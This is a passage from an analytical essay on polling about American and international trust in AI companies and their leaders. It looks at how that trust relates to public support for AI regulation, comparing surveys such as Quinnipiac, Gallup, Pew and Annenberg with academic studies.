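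Gallup found the same ranking when it asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety before their release. Independent experts came first with 72%, followed by the government with 48% and the company that made the system with 37%. Companies probably reached 37% because respondents could choose other testers as well.

Surveys of trust in individual executives partly measure how well known they are, because people rarely say they trust someone they have never heard of. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent AI leaders, according to Euronews (2026). In TechSpot's account of young people's answers, 30% trusted Elon Musk, 29% Mark Zuckerberg and 24% Dario Amodei. Nearly everybody has heard of Zuckerberg, and Amodei is probably less well known, so these figures don't show whether Amodei's warnings earn more trust than Zuckerberg's optimism.

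### How opinion has changed

Americans became more suspicious of AI's leaders between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. In April 2025, Quinnipiac first asked 1,562 adults whether the people leading AI represent their interests, and 5% said yes, 37% said no and 54% didn't know enough to say (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). Eleven months later, the "no" share had risen by 10 points and the "don't know" share had fallen by 8, while the "yes" share was still 5%.

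The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same months, the share who used AI to research things they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about a fifth. Disappointment with the product therefore doesn't explain the rise in expected harm.

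The trend is less clear over a longer period. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Euronews reported in August 2026 that the share who are more concerned had grown from 37% to 52%, and that only 9% were more excited. Among adults under 30, 55% are now more concerned, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking.

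Gallup and Bentley University have asked a similar question since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the last year, but it was lower still in 2023 and 2024. Americans' views of AI have worsened since 2025 but are about where they were in 2023, so quoting only the past year's change makes the decline look longer than it was.

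Opinion shifted most among adults aged 18 to 29. Gallup found that their trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This age group also uses AI most and feels it knows most about it, which is further evidence against the idea that familiarity will bring acceptance.

Opinion may since have leveled off. Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm was 53% in September 2026, close to the 55% of March, despite a summer of alarming news. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, so a change in the sample could not have hidden a change of mind. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 42% in February and March expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 39% in June and July. The difference is small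 enough to be due to chance.

One survey series shows more optimism. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies how companies treat the public, reported that 70% of Americans expect AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous fall. The polling firm Harris surveyed 1,000 adults for it in April 2026. That summer, 18% of respondents told Annenberg that AI's impact on the country would be positive, a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

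Much of the disagreement among polls probably comes from the answers they offer. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of good and harm, and 52% do, which leaves only 9% who say it does more good. Annenberg also offers a middle answer, and 35% choose it. Quinnipiac asks people to choose between good and harm, and 34% choose good. The lack of a middle answer can't fully explain Just Capital's figure, since Quinnipiac lacks one too. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of this kind of research, advises caution because results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The safest comparisons are between two answers to the same question from the same pollster.

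### What people expect AI to do well

Distrust of AI's leaders could simply reflect a belief that the technology is overrated. Most of the evidence points elsewhere. Anthropic asked people to pick their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Help for people with disabilities came second, with 36%. A hope isn't a prediction, of course, and people also hope to win the lottery. But Annenberg asked what people actually expect over the next ten years in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. These are eight of the 13:

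| Area | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |

Annenberg asked about some of these areas in the winter and others in the summer, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between medical research and the other areas is very large. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 57% expect AI to help medical research. Amodei's forecast of faster cures is therefore one of the few benefit claims that most Americans already partly believe.

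People are more doubtful that medical progress from AI will reach them than that it will happen. In April 2025, Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances", and 59% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 24% expected more harm. In March 2026, it asked about "health care" instead, and 43% expected more good and 45% more harm. Part of that change must come from opinion of AI worsening generally over the year. The rest may well come from the wording, since "medical advances" suggests new discoveries, while "health care" also brings to mind treatment people have to pay for. In households earning more than $200,000, 66% thought AI would do more good in health care, compared with 34% in households earning less than $50,000.

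One of the clearest objections was to AI in Denise's line of work. In the same 2025 poll, 71% of Americans said they would not be comfortable with an AI tool that screens health insurance claims, and 23% said they would.

Many people also think AI is already good at ordinary work. Of 14 workplace tasks Anthropic listed, research got the highest rating, with 75% of people saying AI does it as well as humans or better. For service and support, the lowest-rated task, 44% said the same. Yet nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks they thought it did best.

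Using AI seems to ease doubts about the technology more than doubts about jobs. Annenberg found that 72% of heavy AI users expected the technology to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. But the two groups were about equally pessimistic about jobs, with 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expecting a negative effect. Anthropic did find a difference on jobs: 54% of people who use AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it.

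Many Americans are still skeptical about AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 44% picked "skeptical" in March 2025 when asked to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI. A year later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) found that 38% did. Each poll had about 1,100 respondents, so the 6-point fall is only just large enough to take seriously. The share who picked "concerned" held steady at 47%, so people did not become less worried even if they became less skeptical. "Skeptical" can also mean distrust of companies as well as doubt about what AI can do.

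The public also expects slower AI progress than experts do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a project in which both groups forecast AI's capabilities. They seldom agreed, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The public is less optimistic about AI's effects as well. In a 2024 Pew survey, 69% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy over the next 20 years, compared with 21% of the public. Both groups were most optimistic about medical care, where 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected a positive effect.

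### Differences between countries

Europeans seem less hostile to AI developers than Americans, though they are hardly enthusiastic. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns about AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that 42% of respondents thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. Only 31% were confident that AI will benefit humanity.

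Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public and use these figures to argue that this is possible, so they had little reason to understate distrust. Yet their 9-point gap is far narrower than the 50-point gap in Quinnipiac's question about AI leaders. Europeans may be more trusting, but Seismic also did its fieldwork 15 months earlier, and having the public in mind is a lower standard than deserving its trust.

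The contrast with much of Asia is sharper. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and Stanford HAI reports the results. In Singapore, 81% said they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. The average was 54%, and the United States was lowest at 31%. People in these Southeast Asian countries were also more excited than nervous about AI products, and excitement was highest in China and Indonesia.

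Trust varies across Asia. Trust in government regulation was 32% in Japan, barely above the United States, and 46% in South Korea, which was below the average and level with Australia. In India, the share of people who said AI makes them nervous rose by 14 points in a year. Some Western countries, meanwhile, have become more positive about AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who said that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

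Some of the difference may come from how the polls are done. Online surveys in poorer countries reach mainly educated city dwellers, who tend to like AI, and people in some cultures are more likely to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that trust in AI at work was high in India, China and Nigeria and mostly between 40% and 48% in Europe and North America. They addressed the first problem by controlling for age and education, and the differences between countries remained.

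These surveys measure trust in governments or in AI tools, not in the companies that build AI. Ipsos came closest by asking whether companies that use AI will protect people's personal data, and 48% worldwide agreed. A Singaporean might welcome AI because she expects her government to control the companies that build it, even if she thinks no better of those companies than Denise does.

Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of polling by a Washington think tank, concluded that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI well on their own. Americans' reported trust in their government varies with the wording of the question. In the same year, Ipsos found that 31% trust it to regulate AI responsibly, while Pew found that 44% trust it to regulate AI effectively and 47% do not.

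### AI companies compared with other businesses

Americans may distrust AI companies only because they distrust big business. In the Blue Rose survey of December 2025, 64% of 6,265 people agreed that things in America are "rigged for the elite" and that only big corporations and the wealthy can get ahead. In Just Capital's *Americans’ Views on Business 2026* (2026), 54% said companies put their shareholders first. People who think this about companies in general would need a reason to think differently about AI companies.

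The closest available comparison suggests that Americans do not trust AI companies much less than other businesses. In 2026, 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trust businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That September, 24% gave the same two answers when Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies. The questions differ in both wording and subject, since Gallup asked about an activity and Quinnipiac asked about people.

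Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) is more useful in one respect, because it compares many institutions within one survey. On balance, Americans trusted themselves, their families and their friends, and distrusted every other entity on the list, from news organizations to AI companies, though AI companies did not rank last. They did rank last in Anthropic's survey, behind governments and experts, but that list included no other kind of company, so it can't show how a bank or a drug maker would have ranked.

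Party differences also suggest that distrust of AI companies grew out of an older distrust. In the Blue Rose survey, 88% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 called the system rigged, compared with 41% of Trump voters. In Quinnipiac's poll, 54% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said the people leading AI do not represent their interests. The gap is smaller for AI partly because 56% of Republicans said they didn't know enough to answer. Republicans may not stay undecided for long. Gallup found that they trust businesses' use of AI more than other Americans do, but that trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop in any political group.

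If this distrust is mostly a distrust of big business, AI companies will struggle to remove it by improving their products. Campaigners on AI risk will also have difficulty, because voters who see AI companies as similar to banks and insurers may want the same remedies, such as higher taxes and lower prices, and see no need for rules that treat AI as a different kind of danger.

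## Whether people who distrust the companies want more regulation

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and most also want more rules for AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents said AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, while 9% opposed this. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Forty-seven percent wanted American companies to slow development, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

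Support is lower, though still high, when pollsters ask about regulation in general. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025, and that 12% wanted less. Navigator advises progressives, but 61% of the Republicans in its sample also wanted more regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 said AI should face strict regulation because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

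The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research instead asked about the pace of AI development and government priorities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults the center interviewed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control.

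### Why two majorities do not establish a link

The demand effect would explain why so many people both distrust the companies and want rules. But some arithmetic on Quinnipiac's figures shows that both majorities could exist even if the two views were unrelated.

Of every 100 people Quinnipiac interviewed, 74 had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 24 had some or a lot, and 14 did not support the safety standards. If all 14 were among those who distrust the leaders, 60 of those 74 would support the standards, or 81%, and so would everyone who trusts the leaders. If all 14 were instead among those who trust the leaders, everyone who distrusts them would support the standards, but only 10 of the 24 who trust them would, or about 42%.

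Quinnipiac's totals are therefore consistent with distrustful people being anywhere from 58 points more likely to 19 points less likely than trusting people to support the standards. The totals do show that at least 81% of people who distrust AI leaders want the standards, which might be all a campaigner collecting signatures needs to know. But if trusting people are just as willing to sign, the companies could win back the public's trust and still face the same demand for rules.

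Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans in October for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). They found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. They call distrust of big technology companies a "key predictor" of wanting regulation, and cite the 71% who do not trust those companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centers. But these two totals don't show whether people who distrust the companies are more likely to want regulation, because the share who want more of it among people with at least some trust could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

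### People who like AI also want rules

A direct test would compare support for regulation among people who trust AI companies and people who do not. Pollsters more often publish figures for people who use AI heavily or expect good things from it, and these groups are a rough substitute for people who trust the companies.

Anthropic's survey of almost 52,000 Americans comes closest to testing whether people who distrust AI companies want more regulation. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both for work and in their private lives. These heavy users trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI, compared with 71% of the public, and they wanted it involved in much the same areas, such as privacy and child safety.

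This suggests that trust does little to reduce demand for regulation, but the comparison is loose. Heavy users are younger than average and more often male, urban and college-educated, and any of these differences could hide an effect of trust. "Involvement" could also mean government funding for AI research. When Anthropic asked whether AI development should slow down or stop, which would hurt the companies more, heavy users were much less inclined than others to say it should.

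The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* surveyed 1,330 adults in early 2026. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount, and 8% thought it had done too much. The share who said "too little" varied with the impact people expected AI to have on the country over the next ten years. It was 83% among those who expected a very negative impact, 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. The last group contains only about 90 people, so its figure could be off by 10 points either way, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

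Here are the results for the most favorable groups in four surveys, each of which worded its question differently:

| Survey | Group | Want more regulation or government involvement | Everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use AI daily at work and at home | 74% | 71% |
| USC | Use AI daily | 73% | 76% |
| Navigator Research | Love AI | 57% | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Expect a very positive impact | 43% | 65% |

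People who use AI a lot want regulation about as much as anyone else, while people who expect AI to do great good want it less. Support for regulation seems to depend more on how much harm people expect from AI than on how familiar they are with it. People who doubt the claim that AI will make the country better off are much more likely to want regulation, whatever they think of the people selling it.

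Rutgers surveys also suggest that confidence in AI does not strongly reduce demand for regulation. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Yet 57% of Republicans want strict regulation, only 5 points below the share of Democrats who do.

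### A test in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report on their December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They asked each person how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation", and later how much confidence they had in technology companies. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

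Lundgren and Tallberg then used regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs between groups after allowing for other measured differences between them. They report no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support than otherwise similar people who saw it as an opportunity, and people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than those who did not.

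Their appendix complicates that statement. It reports the result for trust from two versions of the analysis, one of which estimates people's average score on the seven-point scale. In that version, people with high trust in technology firms scored 0.133 points *higher* than people with low trust, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.080. Researchers usually call an estimate significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one is only 1.7 times as large.

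The other column estimates the odds that people agreed at all, meaning that they chose 5, 6 or 7. The coefficient for high trust is 0.262 and its standard error is 0.116, a ratio of about 2.3, so this result is significant. High trust multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 1.3. If 70% of people with low trust agreed that AI requires regulation, about 75% of similar people with high trust would. The asterisks in the table are unreliable, because both coefficients have one more than the table's note allows. In both columns, people who trust technology firms are slightly more likely to support regulation, which is the opposite of what the demand effect predicts.

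The regression could leave out part of the effect of distrust, because it compares people who see equal risk in AI, and distrust may increase support for regulation by making AI seem riskier. If Denise thinks her hospital's supplier cuts corners, she has reason to expect more accidents, and she wants an inspector because she expects them.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, trust in technology companies has a correlation of −0.37 with perceived risk and 0.04 with support for regulation, and perceived risk has a correlation of 0.11 with support. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. If trust affects how risky AI seems, these numbers imply that one standard deviation more trust lowers support by about 0.05 standard deviations through perceived risk and raises it by about 0.09 in other ways. Distrust may therefore increase support for regulation by making AI seem riskier,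 but this effect is weak and is outweighed by others.

The measured relationship between trust in companies and support for regulation may be partly an artifact. Some people pick high numbers on every scale, so they appear both to trust companies and to support regulation. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers tend to weaken real correlations. Respondents also answered the trust question after an experiment that presented technology firms as possible regulators, which may have changed their views of those firms. The question was about technology companies in general, so respondents could have been thinking of phone makers rather than AI developers.

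### Where distrust does seem to matter

An earlier American survey supports the demand effect. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 1,099 adults surveyed between May and July 2023. They measured trust in AI companies by asking whether people trusted the companies, whether they thought the makers of language models put safety ahead of profit, and whether they thought an AI's creators could control all its versions.

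The questions were about slowing or banning AI instead of regulating it. People rated their support for public campaigns and government rules to slow AI development, and for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies less were more in favor of slowing AI. Among people with the same demographic traits, politics, trust in government and trust in AI itself, one standard deviation less trust in companies was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more support for slowing AI. The figure fell to 0.14 when the comparison was also limited to people who perceived equal risk. For bans, it was 0.11 before this adjustment and not statistically significant after it. Perceived risk was a much better predictor, at 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans.

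The measure of trust makes the link between distrust and support for regulation look somewhat stronger than it is. Someone who doubts that creators can control their AI is expressing fear of the technology as much as a judgment of the companies, and would naturally want to slow the technology down. Bullock and colleagues also note that the survey's many questions about risk and safety may have influenced people's answers.

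Still, their result conflicts less with Lundgren and Tallberg's than it first appears to. A person can trust AI companies and agree that AI "requires regulation", perhaps because she thinks clear rules help good companies, or because several of the companies ask for rules themselves. It is harder to trust the companies and also want the government to restrain them. Anthropic's heavy users fit this pattern. They want government involvement as much as anyone but are less keen on a slowdown. The two studies also cover different countries and years, so question wording may not fully explain why their results differ. But the evidence so far suggests that distrust adds little to support for regulation in general and more to support for measures that restrain the companies.

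### When almost everyone already agrees

General questions about regulation may also miss the demand effect. If nearly everyone says yes, distrustful people cannot say yes much more often than others do, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

In June 2023, the polling company Forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over in Germany for the federal government. About 90% of those included in a later analysis said there should be legal requirements for AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) studied the answers using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each answer to the others that best predict it, with a table of probabilities for each answer. The network can show how a change in one belief would affect the others, although the arrows do not prove causation.

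Support for legal requirements depended most on what people thought of the European Union's planned AI rules. Among people who considered the rules not strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements, compared with 73% of people who considered them too strict. Opinion of the rules depended in turn on whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable. Of those who strongly agreed that they feared this, 48% considered the rules not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

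Together, these probabilities imply that about 91% of the most fearful people would want legal requirements, compared with about 88% of the least fearful. Fear nearly triples the share who want *stricter* rules but barely changes the share who want rules at all. More than three-quarters of respondents had not heard of the EU's plans, so many of them were probably expressing a general feeling about strictness rather than judging the law.

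The survey did not ask about trust in AI companies, so it cannot test whether distrust increases demand for regulation. But distrust could work as fear of losing control did. Support for legal requirements was so high that a pollster who asked only about them would conclude that this fear hardly matters. Quinnipiac's 86% is nearly as high, so it also leaves little room for differences. Lundgren and Tallberg used a seven-point scale, which left more room, and still found almost no link with trust.

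### What a correlation would leave open

Even if a pollster found that people who distrust AI companies are more likely to want regulation, this would not show that distrust was the reason.

A third factor, such as political party, might produce both attitudes, a problem known as confounding. In the USC survey, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Suppose that Democrats make up 60% of people who distrust AI companies and 40% of people who trust them, that Republicans make up the rest, and that trust makes no difference to views on regulation within either party. Then 79% of distrustful people and 75% of trusting people would want more regulation, even though distrust had no effect on anyone's views about it.

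Bullock and colleagues controlled for political orientation, age, income and education, but a trait they did not measure could still lead people both to distrust companies and to want regulation. An anxious person, for example, may distrust companies and want protection from many kinds of risk.

Wanting regulation could also lead people to distrust the companies. Denise might want independent testing because her hospital's AI assistant produces billing codes that don't exist, and then learn that an industry super PAC is spending money to defeat a testing bill. She would then distrust the companies because they opposed a rule she already wanted. Researchers can't tell whether distrust or support for regulation came first from surveys that question people only once. They would have to follow the same people over time, or change the trust of a randomly chosen group and see whether its support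 for rules changed too.

Perceived risk could be a result of distrust, a cause of it, or both. If distrust makes AI seem dangerous, Bullock and colleagues' estimate of 0.27 is closer to the true effect on support for slowing AI, because distrust affects support partly through perceived risk. If fear of AI makes people distrust the companies, the lower estimate of 0.14 is closer. Both probably happen, which would put the true effect between the two estimates, provided that no unmeasured trait explains the association.

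### Which rules, and who should write them

Distrust may have more influence on the kind of regulation people want than on whether they want it. In the summer of 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of American voters. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to do it and 14% did not. So at least 26% of voters distrusted the executives without supporting an agency, though many of them may have been undecided.

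Lundgren and Tallberg examined such choices with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options. Researchers vary the options' features at random to measure how much each feature affects people's choices. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had a purpose (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). A respondent might choose between national safety rules written by the government and international rules written by technology firms to promote innovation.

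Because the features were assigned at random, proposals aimed at safety and those aimed at innovation were otherwise the same on average, so any difference in how often people chose them must be due to the purpose. People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The difference was largest in Britain and Germany, at more than 20 points, and was 17 points in the United States. In China it was about 1 point and could have been due to chance.

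Who wrote the rules mattered much less. People preferred government authorities to technology firms by only 3 points, both overall and in the United States, and in Brazil they slightly preferred the firms. This can be reconciled with the 82% who did not trust executives to regulate AI, because the experiment made people choose between two rule-makers they might both distrust. The poll question asked about executives alone, so people could reject them without choosing an alternative.

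In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with less confidence in technology companies had a stronger preference for government rules, though even the more trusting group slightly preferred them. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and made several others like it, so the result needs to be replicated. Since every proposal was a form of regulation, the experiment could not show whether distrust makes people want rules in the first place.

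Given more choice, many Americans avoid both companies and existing government bodies. Navigator Research let people pick three entities they would most trust to regulate AI:

| Regulator | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization | 21% |
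| None of those listed | 17% |

Independent experts are popular partly because nobody has yet been subject to their decisions. They can test a model, but they cannot fine its developer or keep it off the market unless a law gives them that power or an official acts on their findings. Quinnipiac's proposal for independent standards also leaves open who would enforce them. People who want experts in charge may therefore have to accept a larger role for the government than they intended.

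Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest and let people choose three answers. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm was the most popular, at 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth, at 44%. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, and slowing development for safety got 27%. Liability requires less work from regulators than an approval board does, but it compensates people only after harm has occurred, so it offers little reassurance to people who fear extinction.

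Like Quinnipiac's, these totals don't show whether distrustful people chose differently from everyone else. They do show that the public's favorite remedies overlap only partly with what risk-focused advocates ask for. A law on liability and independent testing would start with considerable public support. Most people told Quinnipiac that AI companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate their systems' safety, but when Anthropic had people choose among remedies, slowing development came well behind liability.

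### Distrust of government as a regulator

In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Between 26% and 59% therefore distrusted both. The resignation effect should appear in this group.

Most people in the USC survey who had no trust in the government still wanted it to regulate AI more. In the full sample, 59% had no trust at all in the national government to do what is best for society on data centers, and 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Even if the other 24% all had no trust in the government, 35 of every 59 people with no trust would still have said it was doing too little. This result is similar to what Aghion and colleagues' model predicts when people think business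 is worse than government.

The political parties show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet in the Annenberg survey, which began the same day, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. However, Democrats may have been criticizing a Republican administration in both answers, and even people who are resigned can say that the government does too little.

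Comparisons between countries do not show much resignation either. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 55% of adults in 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India and lowest in Greece. But India had the lowest average agreement that AI requires regulation among the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied. Across their whole sample, trust in government was not significantly associated with support for regulation after they controlled for other factors.

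Bullock and colleagues offer the best evidence that doubts about government matter. Among people with equal trust in AI companies and in AI itself, those who trusted the government more were slightly more supportive of slowing AI, by 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust. The raw correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI was negative (−0.28), but people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies.

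That figure rose to 0.23 with a broader measure that also covered whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI and could enforce the rules effectively. The belief that rules can work therefore seems to matter more than trust in the people who make them. This belief is close to what political scientists call efficacy, and it leaves room for a modest resignation effect. Denise may think poorly of Congress and still want an inspector, as long as she believes an inspector could shut something down. She has less reason to want one if she hears that the companies will get around any rule, even from someone campaigning for a rule.

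## How people and commentators explain the companies' motives

People who think AI companies promise cures to make money could think the companies issue warnings for the same reason. If many people reason this way, campaigners who quote worried executives may be weakening their own case. Fixed-choice polls are poor at detecting this reasoning, because respondents who tell Quinnipiac they have no trust at all in AI's leaders aren't asked why. People's explanations in their own words are more informative, but few researchers have collected them.

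### Spoken answers about AI companies

The polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 American adults answer questions about AI aloud between March 23 and April 3 for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), then transcribed and categorized their answers. It quoted Elon Musk's warnings that AI is an existential risk to civilization and that it is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?"

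The warnings made an impression on many respondents, but most did not trust Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, to manage the danger. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he warns about AI while building it. A sizable minority defended him, saying his intelligence and record make him better placed than most people to manage the danger.

People who notice this contradiction may decide that Musk doesn't mean his warning and discount it, since nobody would build something he thought could end civilization. Or they may decide that he means it and is reckless, which makes the warning more frightening. Slingshot asked about managing risk, not honesty, so the answers don't show how many people reached each conclusion. Musk is also an unusual case, because when Slingshot asked about Grok, xAI's chatbot, people's opinions depended less on the product than on how they already felt about him.

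Slingshot also told respondents that an unnamed "AI executive" had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Forty-eight percent reacted with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Some called for regulation, and a smaller number thought it was already too late to stop the process. Slingshot's summary doesn't mention anyone dismissing the forecast as a sales pitch, though it could serve as one, since employers might well pay for software that replaces half their junior staff.

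People may have believed the warning that AI would take jobs because they could see some of it happening. A 38-year-old Republican in New Jersey said AI was already taking over paid jobs "right this minute". Nobody can confirm a warning of extinction that way, so people may judge it more by who gives it.

Most respondents had little to say about the six AI companies named in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. One who did have an opinion, a 75-year-old Democrat in New Jersey, thought many of the companies were trying to do good but expected them to cut corners on safety because "profit is their bottom line". She distrusts what the companies will do but doesn't accuse them of lying, and her answer implies that she sees a danger to guard against.

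People were more likely to trust a company's motives when it had given something up. Slingshot told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Members of both parties praised Anthropic, and some saw the blacklisting as a vindication. The question described Anthropic favorably, so the praise is better evidence of how people respond when they hear of a sacrifice than of how they otherwise view the company.

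YouGov also conducted open-ended interviews and sorted what Americans want AI companies to know into 13 themes, including corporate trust and long-term existential risk. It concluded that people want AI that earns trust "through proof rather than hype", which sounds more like skepticism about benefits than cynicism about warnings.

### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

The most direct evidence on why people reject a warning is three years old. In 2023, for Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers recruited 1,101 Americans from an online panel and showed them the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. They then categorized the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed with it. An answer could fit more than one theme:

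| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Suspicion of the signatories' motives does not appear among the themes. Rethink Priorities made a separate category for the point about a physical body, which only two people raised, so it would probably have reported suspicion of motives if even a handful of people had voiced it. A few respondents speculated that films had made others worried, which would make the warning a mistake rather than a sales tactic.

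Some people rejected the warning because they had confidence in the companies. One argued that AI developers can clearly control their products, since most have filtered out illegal and sexual content. He might have found the warning easier to accept if he had distrusted the developers more.

Rethink Priorities reproduces the statement without names, so respondents may not have known that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed it. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, and the researchers did not weight the sample to match the population. They caution that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. Cynicism about motives was not a common spontaneous objection in 2023, but it could easily have become one since, as AI companies have grown richer and better known.

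### Distrust and fear in the same people

No published poll appears to have asked people directly whether AI companies' warnings are sincere. A pollster could quote a named executive's warning and ask whether he believes it, says it to help his company, or both. The "both" option would matter because people who pick it are cynical about the speaker but may still take the warning seriously.

Two results from the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll limit how much discounting there can be. In the poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of Americans must therefore belong to both groups. Even at that minimum, nearly two-thirds of the people who distrust AI's leaders are concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

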